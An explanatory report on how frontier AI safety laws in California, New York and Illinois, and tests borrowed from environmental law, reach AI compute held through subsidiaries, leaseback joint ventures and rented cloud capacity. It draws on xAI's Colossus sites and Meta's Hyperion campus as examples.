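# Safety regulation of AI compute held through affiliates, subsidiaries and cloud contracts

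## What counts as AI compute, and who owns, runs and uses it?

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. Safety laws for the most capable models usually apply first to the developer, the company that trains the model. But the computers often belong to a subsidiary, a joint venture with an investment fund, or a rival that rents out capacity. Whether a developer's duties extend to those computers, and to the companies that hold them, depends on how each law defines the people and places it covers. Regulators of other hazardous industries have long faced the same problem with ancillary facilities, which are installations that serve a regulated main activity, such as a fuel store beside a power station.

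### What a training cluster contains

A training cluster is a large number of AI chips, networked so that they can work together on one training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving cloud companies a role in AI regulation, puts the number of chips in the data centres behind advanced models in the tens of thousands. The chips also need servers, storage, network cables, cooling equipment, a power supply and a building to house them.

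The Colossus and Colossus II data centres in the Memphis area train the Grok models of xAI, an AI company that the rocket maker SpaceX has acquired. In the registration statement for its share offering, SpaceX (2026) puts their combined computing capacity at about 1.0 gigawatt; the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. Both sites are converted industrial buildings with cooling piped directly to the chips, large batteries, and gas turbines "behind the meter" (on the customer's side of the grid connection). SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus came online in 122 days and the first at Colossus II in 91.

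Chips and buildings are separate assets, and the chips can cost more. Meta's quarterly report to 31 March lists $106.0 billion of servers and network assets and $58.8 billion of buildings, before depreciation (Meta, 2026). Not all of those servers do AI work, but the split explains why one company may be willing to own the servers while another owns the building.

Engineers measure training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, working at 40% of full speed, together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and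 New York frontier laws, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 290 days. A threshold in operations therefore applies to the total computation used to train a model, regardless of where the chips are or who owns them.

A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. SpaceX expects its coming models to have several trillion of them. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. While the model trains or answers users, copies of the weights have to be in a data centre's storage and chip memory. The model's security therefore depends partly on the locks, staff and network equipment at that site, which may belong to another company.

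### Seven roles

The land, building and chips of a data centre can each have a different owner. A power supplier provides the electricity, and a facility operator keeps the power, cooling and physical security running. A cloud provider may rent out the computing power over a network, and a developer uses it to train a model. A single company can fill all seven of these roles, or they can be split among as many as seven companies.

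The "operator" of a facility is whoever runs it, who may be neither its owner nor its user. The term is ambiguous when one company runs the chips and another runs the cooling plant, because both can fairly claim to be the operator. An overview for data-centre investors on Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm articles, separates operators from the companies that take their capacity: the largest cloud companies ("hyperscalers"), newer firms that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") and tenants who lease space. These parties use contracts to divide regulatory responsibilities among themselves. A lease can settle who does the work and who pays for it, but it cannot change who is legally responsible. For example, the overview notes that where a country classes data centres as critical infrastructure, the operator cannot pass its resilience and reporting obligations down to tenants.

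Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres rather than the physical site. This is sensible if the aim is to find someone to give orders to, but it works less well when the owner and the operator are different entities, which is now common.

### Four arrangements

Four arrangements cover most of the ground, and each needs a fixed name:

- A *developer-owned site*: the company that trains the model owns the data centre and the chips.
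- A *subsidiary-owned site*: a separate company in the developer's corporate group owns some or all of them.
- A *leaseback site*: a joint venture or special-purpose vehicle (a company created to hold one asset or project) owns the data centre, and the developer leases it.
- *Rented capacity*: a cloud provider holds the chips and sells the developer the use of them.

Colossus is the obvious example of a developer-owned site, since SpaceX tells investors that "we also own and operate the physical compute infrastructure" behind its models. But "we" includes the acquired xAI business, and company accounts generally treat a whole group as one. Meta explains in its notes that its figures combine Meta Platforms, Inc. with the subsidiaries in which it has a controlling financial interest. Meta's balance sheet therefore doesn't show which company in the group has title to the $106 billion of servers.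 Property records may show that a subsidiary owns a site that appears developer-owned in a securities filing.

A subsidiary seems to own at least part of Colossus II. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the American civil rights organisation filed in a federal court in Mississippi in April, concerns the gas plant that powers the data centre. It alleges that MZX Tech LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI, owns the land in Southaven, Mississippi, and owns and operates the turbines there, and that xAI belongs to SpaceX. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a July settlement concerning the same plant, also treats the land as MZX's, describing 69 temporary turbines that the company operates "on its property".

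Ownership of the computing equipment is less clear. The Commission refers to "MZX's advanced computing facilities", the NAACP calls Colossus II xAI's data centre, and SpaceX calls it "ours". These descriptions could all be true in some sense, and none establishes which company owns the chips.

Hyperion, a campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a leaseback site. Meta (2025) announced in October of that year that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of a joint venture and Meta 20%. The deal went roughly as follows:

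1. Meta put in the land and the half-built structures.
2. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion out to Meta.
3. The two sides committed to fund their shares of some $27 billion in development costs. Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling debt to bond investors.
4. The venture will own the finished campus and lease all of it to Meta, for four years at first, with options that stretch to 20.
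5. Meta guaranteed part of the campus's value in case it leaves.

The structure depends on the guarantee. Four years is short for a lease of this kind, which usually runs for ten or more according to Bisnow, a property-news outlet, and lenders to a building with one tenant will worry that the tenant will leave when the lease ends. If Meta ends or declines to renew a lease and certain other conditions are met, it pays the gap between the property's value at that time and an agreed threshold. For example, if the threshold for one building were $5 billion and its market value $3 billion, Meta would owe $2 billion. The thresholds total about $28 billion and decline over time. Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, although it holds only a 20% stake.

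Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the main reason for the arrangement is to keep the debt off Meta's books. Accountants would require Meta to include the venture in its accounts if Meta had the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta concluded that those activities are finding later tenants and selling the properties, and that it does not direct them. This is a financial judgement and does not settle who controls the doors, the cooling and the network. Its effect on a safety duty depends on the test of control in each statute. The borrower is also hard to identify from the outside. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025) reports that the joint venture, nicknamed Beignet, issued the bonds, while Meta's announcement places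 the debt on Blue Owl's side of the deal.

At Hyperion, the seven roles are split among different companies. The venture owns the land and buildings. The power company Entergy is building a gas plant next door that will supply some of the electricity. Meta manages the property and will be the developer using it. The $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, so the deal doesn't cover chips, and Meta will presumably supply its own.

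In July, Meta (2026) announced a venture much like Hyperion with funds managed by BlackRock, the asset manager, for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas. The funds again own 80% and Meta 20%. The campus will cost about $14 billion, with $12.5 billion of debt financing BlackRock's share. Meta contributes assets worth about $2.3 billion and takes about $1 billion back out. This leaves it with $1.3 billion in the venture, close to one fifth of the total when combined with BlackRock's $4.9 billion in cash. Meta will manage the campus and initially be its only occupant.

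The best-documented recent case of rented capacity is again in Memphis. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent computing capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the terms from SpaceX's filing. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or $15 billion a year, with a lower rate for the first two months, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If either did, Anthropic would have 90 days to rewrite any safety plan it had written around a particular building there.

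SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 at Colossus II when it signed. The same data centre is therefore in-house for one developer and rented for another, so the four names describe a developer's relation to a site and cannot be used to classify sites. Large developers also use more than one of these arrangements. At the end of March, alongside its own servers and the two ventures, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contractual commitments, mostly for outside cloud capacity and further spending on servers, data centres and consumer hardware.

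### Why the owner's identity matters in law

Each company has a separate legal personality, meaning that it owns its own property, signs its own contracts and is liable for its own breaches. Even a parent that holds every share in a subsidiary does not own the subsidiary's data centre. A safety duty on one company therefore does not bind the other unless the law extends it. Courts can disregard this separation, but they do so rarely and mostly in cases of abuse.

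The Southaven dispute shows lawyers working around this. The NAACP named both xAI and MZX as defendants, pleaded that each is a "person" under the Clean Air Act, and separately alleged that xAI is itself an operator of the plant, so it did not rely on xAI's ownership of MZX. SpaceX, at the top of the ownership chain, is not a defendant. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality, by contrast, made its agreement with MZX alone. The commission accepted that the turbines had not violated state permitting rules, and in return MZX agreed to a list of conditions. The order places no obligation on xAI or SpaceX, although both probably have a say in whether MZX complies.

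A legislature can get round the problem in two ways. It can bind the subsidiary directly, for instance by including "affiliates" in the definition of the regulated person, or it can require the parent to use its power over the subsidiary, so that a failure at the subsidiary's site becomes the parent's own breach. The second approach depends on how much power the regulated company has over the site's operator. A parent can normally replace the managers of a company it owns outright. A 20% partner has only the powers its contracts give it, and a cloud customer may have little more than the right to leave.

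### Whom, where and what

Anyone drafting such a law has to decide separately whom it binds, which facilities it covers, and what must happen there. The Southaven order, for example, binds MZX and covers the 69 turbines listed in an appendix, all at one address. It requires MZX to run the listed emission controls, shut down each turbine by a set date, bring in no more turbines after 15 July, and report every two weeks.

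AI statutes are often broad in one respect and narrow in another. A law could count a whole corporate group's revenue when determining whether a developer is large enough to regulate, but impose no duties on the other companies in the group. It could bind the right company without mentioning any facility. It could also cover every large data centre in a state but require them only to disclose their water use.

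Ownership of compute matters more for some of the four kinds of safety duty than for others. Risk assessment, in which the developer studies what a model could do before training or releasing it, is affected least, because the developer can do most of the work wherever the chips are. Protecting model weights is harder to do remotely. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to help with this through both physical security and cybersecurity. Their scheme would also cover providers that are part of an AI company, so that a developer could not avoid it by treating its computing as an internal matter.

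Incident reporting depends on who notices first. If an intruder gets into a server hall, the first to notice may well be the facility operator's guard or the cloud provider's engineer, neither of whom works for the developer. Inspection requires someone with the authority to let the inspector in. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither the American executive order on AI then in force nor the EU's proposed AI Act had developed practical ways to do spot checks. An inspector with powers only over the developer would face a further difficulty at a leaseback or rented site, where the developer might be willing to admit her but have no right to.

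## How do other safety laws bring ancillary facilities under an operator's duties?

When a factory relies on a fuel store, waste plant or generator that belongs to someone else, environmental regulators use three tests to decide whether that facility counts as part of the factory. The tests are common control (who can give orders at both places), physical proximity (how near they are to each other), and functional or technical connection (whether and how one serves the other). Companies and regulators have disputed all three, largely because a facility needs a permit only once it reaches a threshold, and two small facilities may together cross a threshold that neither reaches alone.

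### The American test for a single source

Under the Clean Air Act, a large source of air pollution needs permits. A programme called New Source Review covers building or expanding the source, and another called Title V covers operating it. Under the federal rules for both, a permitting authority treats several polluting activities as one source only if they meet three conditions:

1. They belong to the same industrial grouping, meaning that the first two digits of their industry codes match.
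2. They are on contiguous or adjacent land.
3. The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.

The US Environmental Protection Agency explained the origin of these three conditions in a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental regulator about a company called Meadowbrook Energy (EPA 2018). A federal appeals court had held in 1979 that a "source" should match the common-sense notion of a plant, and the agency wrote the conditions the next year to approximate that. It accounted for functional connection through the industrial grouping, so a facility that supports another takes the industry code of the one it serves. For example, a boiler house that mainly serves a paper mill takes the mill's code, but to be part of the same source it must also be near the mill and under common control with it.

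That left functional connection with a modest role, but for years EPA gave it a larger one, using it as evidence of common control in some cases and of adjacency in others. A court rejected EPA's reading of "adjacent" in 2012, and EPA narrowed its reading of "common control" in 2018.

### What counts as control

Neither the Clean Air Act nor EPA's regulations define common control. In 1980 the agency said it would be guided by a definition from securities law, under which control is the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contract or other means. A 1996 memorandum on military bases went further by including the power to influence production levels, and officials also considered shared staff, shared equipment and whether one business depended on the other. In some cases EPA found common control based on influence alone. These companies often had contracts under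 which one bought all or part of the other's output.

Meadowbrook planned to build a plant next to Keystone Sanitary Landfill to turn the landfill's gas into pipeline fuel. The sites were contiguous and the two businesses had the same two-digit industry code, so the case depended on control. Neither company owned any part of the other. The landfill expected to send its gas to Meadowbrook, which expected to buy all of it. But the landfill kept enough flares to burn all its gas if Meadowbrook closed. Meadowbrook had to take only what it could process, and it was looking for other suppliers.

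EPA found that its own precedents could support either answer, which is a fair sign that a test needs work. It replaced them with a narrower one that has two parts:

- *Power, not influence.* One company controls another if it can dictate a decision and leave the other no real choice. The power can come from share ownership, from a contract, or from circumstances that leave only one course open.
- *Relevant decisions only.* The power has to extend to decisions that could affect whether an air-pollution requirement applies, or whether the other company complies with it. Examples are decisions to build equipment that pollutes, how to run it, whether to install pollution controls, and how to monitor and report.

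Meadowbrook could force the landfill to use its flares by refusing the gas, and EPA conceded that this was arguably a form of control. But Meadowbrook could not make the landfill violate its permit, because only the landfill operated the flares. EPA therefore advised that the two were not under common control.

In one of EPA's examples, a company provides security for both its own facility and its neighbour's, which EPA considers irrelevant to an air permit. Under a law against the theft of model weights, the same arrangement at a data centre would presumably be one of the most important facts about the site. The same contract can therefore give a company control under one law but not under another.

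EPA's main argument for the narrower test is fairness. Under Title V, a responsible official must certify that the whole source complies with its permit. If the source includes a neighbour's equipment, the official must certify things she may have no right to see, and her company may be liable for decisions it could not make. Meadowbrook had pointed out that this liability could be criminal.

This is persuasive when the companies are independent, but weaker when a company has chosen to split its operations, because a company that writes its own contracts can choose how little power to keep. EPA anticipated this and wrote that nobody should use the new approach to evade the rules by artificially separating a source. But it's hard to see how a regulator would prove that a separation is artificial when the contracts do make each side independent.

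The letter is a statement of policy and does not bind the states, which make most of these decisions under EPA-approved programmes. EPA (2018) restated the test that October when it answered questions from Wisconsin's regulator about another landfill-gas case.

### How near is "adjacent"?

The leading case on proximity is *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA, et al*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided in 2012 in an opinion by Judge Suhrheinrich. Control was not in dispute, because Summit owned both the plant, which removed sulphur compounds from natural gas, and the wells that supplied it. The wells were spread over about 43 square miles. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, they were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between.

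According to Justia's case summary, *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), the plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of the relevant pollutants a year. The usual Title V threshold is 100 tons, so adding the emissions from even a few wells could have made Summit a major source. EPA counted the wells with the plant, reasoning that they were "truly interrelated" and therefore adjacent despite the distance between them.

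The court disagreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that "adjacent" ordinarily means physically near, and that one place supplying another does not make them adjacent. The court vacated EPA's decision and sent the case back for the agency to decide whether the sites were physically close enough.

*Summit* binds federal courts in the Sixth Circuit's four states, which include Tennessee. EPA has since moved in the same direction nationally. Its 2016 rule for oil and gas treats separate sites as adjacent only if they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment. In 2019 guidance for other industries, EPA adopted physical proximity as the test of adjacency, without a fixed distance.

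EPA's original view had some merit. An engineer would regard a gas field with one owner and one processing plant as a single operation, and spreading out the wells doesn't make the field's pollution harmless. But a purely functional test has no obvious limit, since pipelines and power lines connect most industrial sites in some way. A proximity test is easier to apply, though it lets a company benefit from leaving a gap between its sites.

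### Technical connection in European law

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive relies more on functional connection. It requires permits for "installations", which include combustion plants with a thermal input of 50 megawatts or more. An installation is a stationary technical unit where a listed activity takes place, together with any "directly associated activities" on the same site that have a "technical connection" with the listed activity and could affect emissions and pollution.

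Common ownership is not one of the conditions, so a fuel store or a water-treatment plant can be part of an installation even if a different company runs it. Member states may issue one permit covering parts of an installation with different operators, and the permit must then set out what each operator is responsible for. This addresses EPA's fairness objection in a different way, by having the regulator decide what the facility is and then divide the duties among the companies there, so that no company has to certify a neighbour's equipment. The regulator has more work, however, because it must understand the contracts well enough to divide the duties sensibly.

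The EU Court of Justice explained technical connection in its 2016 *EPZ* judgment (C-158/15). The case arose under the EU's emissions trading directive, which has a very similar definition of an installation. EPZ ran a coal-fired power station in the Netherlands and stored its coal across a public road, with a conveyor belt linking the store to the plant. Stored coal slowly heats up and oxidises, so some of it is lost before it reaches the furnace. The dispute was about how to treat the lost coal in EPZ's emissions accounts.

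The Court held that the coal store was part of the installation. Storing the coal was directly associated with generating electricity because the power station could not run without the store. The conveyor belt and the way the store was organised created a technical connection between the store and the power station. The lost coal had therefore never left the installation, so EPZ could not deduct it as exported fuel.

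A public road between the facilities made no difference in *EPZ*, but the case doesn't establish how far apart two facilities can be. It also concerned the emissions trading definition, which lacks the Industrial Emissions Directive's express requirement that associated activities be "on the same site", so a regulator applying that directive to facilities in different towns would have difficulty relying on *EPZ*.

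The Seveso III Directive aims to prevent major accidents involving dangerous substances. It regulates an "establishment", meaning the whole location under an operator's control where such substances are present, including common or related infrastructure. This can include pipework, warehouses, jetties and private railway sidings. The operator is normally whoever runs or controls the site, but national law can extend the term to someone with decisive economic or decision-making power over the site's technical operation. That might cover a customer with unusually strong contractual rights.

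This approach is weak when two companies share a site. If each controls its own half of a chemical terminal, there are two establishments, and each company counts only its own chemicals against the thresholds. Seveso III partly addresses this with a rule on "domino effects". Authorities must identify groups of establishments that are close enough to make an accident at one of them more likely or more serious. The operators must then exchange information, but each remains responsible for its own establishment.

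### The turbines at Memphis and Southaven

xAI's gas turbines provide a case in which the ancillary facility serves a data centre. The dispute over them concerns air pollution, and nothing in it depends on whether the Grok models are safe. It is useful here because several companies in one group hold the land, the turbines and the permits, and the litigation has put much of this on paper. The details in the table come from the NAACP's complaint and are allegations.

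| Site | Who holds the property | Power and air permits |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | CTC Property LLC, a wholly owned xAI subsidiary, has leased it since March 2024 | CTC Property has a permit for on-site turbines that allows 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year |
| Colossus II, Memphis | xAI acquired it in March 2025 | The Southaven gas plant supplies power |
| Gas plant, Southaven | MZX Tech acquired it in July 2025 | MZX has a permit for 41 permanent turbines that allows 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year; it does not cover the temporary turbines |
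| Colossus III, Southaven | xAI or its subsidiaries own it | xAI had not said by April 2026 how it would power the site |

The temporary turbines at Southaven easily meet the three American conditions for being counted together, since they share an address, an owner and a purpose. The complaint lists 27 turbines that could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, an average of 63 tons each. Even if all of that came from the 13 turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a treatment that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas, those 13 would average about 131 tons each. The threshold for a major source is 250 tons, so each turbine would probably fall below it alone, but together they could emit almost seven times that amount.

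Emissions from separate sites are harder to aggregate. NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) sets out the rule on hazardous air pollutants, which requires a contiguous area and common control but not a shared industrial grouping. A source is major if it can emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant. CTC Property's permit application listed 9.5 tons of formaldehyde for 15 turbines at Colossus, and the NAACP estimates 19 tons for the 27 at Southaven. xAI wholly owns the subsidiaries at both sites, so common control should be easy to show. If common control alone were enough, the Memphis turbines would belong to a major source. But the sites are several miles apart and in different states, so CTC Property can count its turbines separately and stay below the threshold.

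It is less clear whether the gas plant and Colossus II would be combined. The group controls both, and the plant could arguably take the data centre's industry code because it supports the data centre. Adjacency is harder to show, because the two are about a mile apart, on either side of the state line. That is well beyond the quarter-mile that EPA allows for oil and gas sites, and under *Summit* the power supply connecting them would not make them adjacent. *Summit* binds the federal courts in Tennessee but not those in Mississippi, which is in the Fifth Circuit, so courts on either side of the line could in principle disagree about whether to combine the two. The NAACP has not asked a court to combine them and does not need to, because the gas plant is large enough alone.

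In its complaint, the NAACP instead focuses on who operates the plant, alleging that xAI managed or directed decisions about pollution there. That wording resembles the US Supreme Court's test for a parent company's liability in *Bestfoods*. Much of the evidence concerns Brent Mayo, xAI's vice-president of operations. In July 2025 he wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality as a representative of xAI about plans for "our property" in the county, and the department addressed its reply to him at xAI. MZX had also authorised him to sign its air-regulation documents. The NAACP also alleges that xAI directed how fast turbines were acquired and built for the plant.

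EPA now considers these kinds of decisions relevant to control, and it lists a parent's authority over its subsidiary as one way a company can have control. Yet the complaint doesn't plead common control, and xAI does not seem to have contested it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), xAI argued in its motion to dismiss that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and that citizen lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. xAI could still deny later in the case that it is an operator.

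Control might be harder to establish if an outside company owned some of the generating equipment. Solaris (2026), a power-equipment company, told investors in February that its joint venture Stateline Power would supply about 900 megawatts to an AI data centre, and that another party holds a non-controlling interest in the venture. The customer is probably xAI, though Solaris describes it there only as an AI data centre. If a venture like this owned turbines that MZX ran, share ownership would show little about who controlled them. A regulator would have to read the contracts to find out who decides when the turbines run and who maintains the emission controls.

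The main dispute so far has been whether turbines on trailers need a permit. Mississippi's regulator told the company in 2025 that they did not, provided they stayed on flatbed trailers and left within twelve months. On 30 October 2026 Judge Debra Brown rejected that defence, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. She also rejected xAI's other two arguments and allowed the claims to proceed.

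In June the US Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). On 19 October Judge Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the case. She held that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act.

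No court has yet decided whether xAI or MZX broke the law. The NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction was still undecided after the ruling of 30 October. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported on 30 November that the federal government had then asked for permission to appeal against the refusal to dismiss. Meanwhile, the state regulator has given the company five more months to run some of the temporary turbines because the permanent ones are late.

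### What carries over to computing

A test based on control can also apply to AI compute if the law specifies which decisions count. For an air permit, these are decisions about turbines and filters. For the security of model weights, they would include who may enter the server hall, who administers the network and who can copy data from storage.

EPA's 2018 test, applied to these decisions, would give different results for the arrangements described earlier. Meta probably controls physical security at the Hyperion campus because it manages the campus, even though it owns only 20% of the venture. Anthropic's right to leave Colossus at short notice surely gives it influence over SpaceX, which would have counted under EPA's older approach. Under the 2018 test, Anthropic would control security at the site only if its contract let it dictate what SpaceX does, or if SpaceX had no real alternative.

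Functional connection also carries over to AI compute, and may be easier to establish than it was for Summit's wells. Chips that work on the same training run constantly exchange the results of their calculations, and network records would show this. However, a law on model safety would treat training as the main activity and the data centre as ancillary, whereas in the Southaven case the gas plant is the regulated facility and the data centre is its customer.

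Such a law would also need a limit, or it would extend to every company that sells electricity or water to the data centre. The Industrial Emissions Directive offers a useful one, because it covers an associated activity only if the activity could affect pollution. The equivalent test for AI would be whether events at the facility could affect the security or behaviour of the model. Storage that holds the weights would clearly qualify. A gas turbine usually would not, since its failure might stop a training run but would not give anyone a copy of the model.

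Proximity is a poor test of which computers belong together, because one training run can use several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Suppose a developer used four clusters of 25,000 chips, each 500 miles from the next, for one training run. If the long-distance links caused no delay, and each chip performed as in the earlier example, the four clusters would together reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Under *Summit*'s reading of "adjacent", they would be four separate facilities, each with a quarter of the computation. A proximity test can also group computers that do separate work. SpaceX and Anthropic both use Colossus II, but they train different models there. US export law already uses the term "linked data centers" for connected sites.

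Distance still matters for some duties. Each of the four sites needs its own guards and locks, and an inspector can be at only one site at a time. A law could therefore count the clusters together when deciding whether the developer is above a threshold, then impose the physical duties site by site.

A law on AI compute would also have to specify whether to count clusters that could train a model together or only those that do. Counting only actual use is simpler to justify, but the developer may not owe any duties until the training run is under way. The Industrial Emissions Directive offers a precedent for counting potential use. If the regulator judges that two combustion plants could reasonably discharge their waste gases through a common chimney, it adds their capacities together, even if the company has built two chimneys.

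## Do American frontier AI laws reach a developer's affiliates and their data centres?

Three American states have passed safety laws for developers of the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lawmakers amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties do not apply until 2028.

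All three laws regulate the developer. Its affiliates' revenue helps determine how much they require of it, but the laws place no duties on the affiliates. They also have no rules for the data centres where the developer trains its models, so they can affect those data centres only through the developer. SB 1047, the broader Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included rules for data centres.

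The texts match almost word for word in many places, because New York's amendments and the Illinois act both borrow from California's. They differ on several points that matter for compute:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Definition of "person" | None in the act's own list | Includes a "group of persons acting in concert" | Includes the same phrase |
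| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ownership disclosure | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Power to inspect a site | None | None | None |

### What "affiliate" does

The laws apply to a *frontier developer*, broadly a person who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties fall on a *large frontier developer*, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. All three states use this definition, which matters only for the revenue test.

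Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, even for failing to report an incident. The engrossed Illinois bill, the version that passed its first chamber, has the same limit.

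Suppose a lab earns $80 million a year and a company with $5 billion in revenue owns 60% of it. Their combined revenue is $5.08 billion, about ten times the threshold, so the lab counts as large. If five investment funds each owned 20% of the lab instead, and none could direct it, their revenue would not count, however large it was. The lab would then be far below the threshold, even with the same model and chips.

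The second answer is less certain than the first, because none of the three laws defines control. Their definition of "affiliate" closely follows American securities law, so a court might well borrow that law's broad meaning of control, as EPA did for air permits in 1980. Under that meaning, a fund with 20% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board could be a controlling person. In New York and Illinois, several funds that vote together might also count as a controlling person, because those states' laws treat a group of persons acting in concert as a "person". But a cloud provider does not become an affiliate merely because the lab depends on it for chips, at least if courts require power and not just influence, as EPA now does.

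The revenue test can give an odd result when a group puts its computers in a separate company. Suppose a lab earns $250 million from customers and pays $300 million in rent to a sister company that owns its data centre. Adding the two companies' gross revenues gives $550 million, which makes the lab large. Consolidated accounts would show $250 million, because they exclude rent paid within the group. The laws do not specify which method to use. A regulator would probably accept the consolidated figure, since otherwise a lab could become large just by moving its data centre into a subsidiary.

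An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have covered smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, lists the changes the bill's supporters made to address opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A lab with $200 million in revenue and no controlling owner would have counted as large under the earlier draft.

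### Splitting the training between two companies

The laws add affiliates' revenue together but have no matching rule for computation. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then passes it to a sister company. The sister company adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards the model for good outputs. The total is 1.2 × 10^26. On the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, the first stage would take about 23 days and the second about 12. The two companies could take turns on the same machines.

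The finished model is almost certainly a "frontier model", because that definition depends on the total computation used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The frontier developer is harder to identify. California and New York define one as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The first company used 80% of that amount and its sister used 40%. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for a model that exceeds the threshold.

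A regulator could argue that the sister "used" all 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because it built on a model that already contained the first company's work. But this reading covers far too many people, since anyone who spent a few thousand dollars adjusting an openly published frontier model would become a frontier developer. The words about the person's own use seem intended to prevent that.

Illinois left those words out. Its frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. The text does not require the person to have supplied all of that computing power, so the Illinois definition more easily covers the sister company and, unfortunately, a person adjusting a published model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law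 firm's guide for clients, describes the threshold definitions in the three states as materially identical. That is true for a company that does all its own training, but the difference in wording could decide a case like this one.

The definition of "person" gives New York and Illinois a better argument. Two sister companies carrying out their parent's plan to train one model are a fairly clear example of a group acting in concert. Treated as a single person, they have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and are a frontier developer. Their lawyers would reply that each legislature added affiliates together for revenue and chose not to do so for computing. This is a respectable argument, but the group reading still seems stronger because the definition of "person" applies throughout each law and does not depend on the word "affiliate". The group reading leaves open which company must publish the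 framework and which one pays the penalty if nobody does.

The parent might also be a frontier developer in its own right. If it ordered both stages, it arguably initiated the training of a frontier model and intended to use more than 10^26 operations, through companies it controls. This argument could help a regulator in California, where SB 53's definitions do not include "person", so the regulator would have to look to general state law for the idea of a group.

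None of these arguments works well when the two companies are unrelated. If one publishes its model and the other downloads it and adds the rest, they have no common plan or parent. California will have regular chances to revisit the question, because from January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", although only the legislature can change them.

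Leasing, at least, does not help a developer avoid the threshold, because a developer that rents every chip has still "used" the computing power. A company that only owns the chips or the building has not trained a model, so the joint venture that owns Meta's Hyperion campus, for example, would not become a frontier developer just because Meta trained a frontier model there.

### Which duties follow the model into the data centre

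The requirement on model weight security comes closest to regulating a physical place. A large developer's safety framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". It makes no exception for weights on someone else's servers. Catastrophic risk also includes risk from the developer's "storage" of a model, so a developer could hardly claim that where it keeps the weights is irrelevant.

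However, the developer writes the framework. As the California committee pointed out, SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage these risks. New York is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

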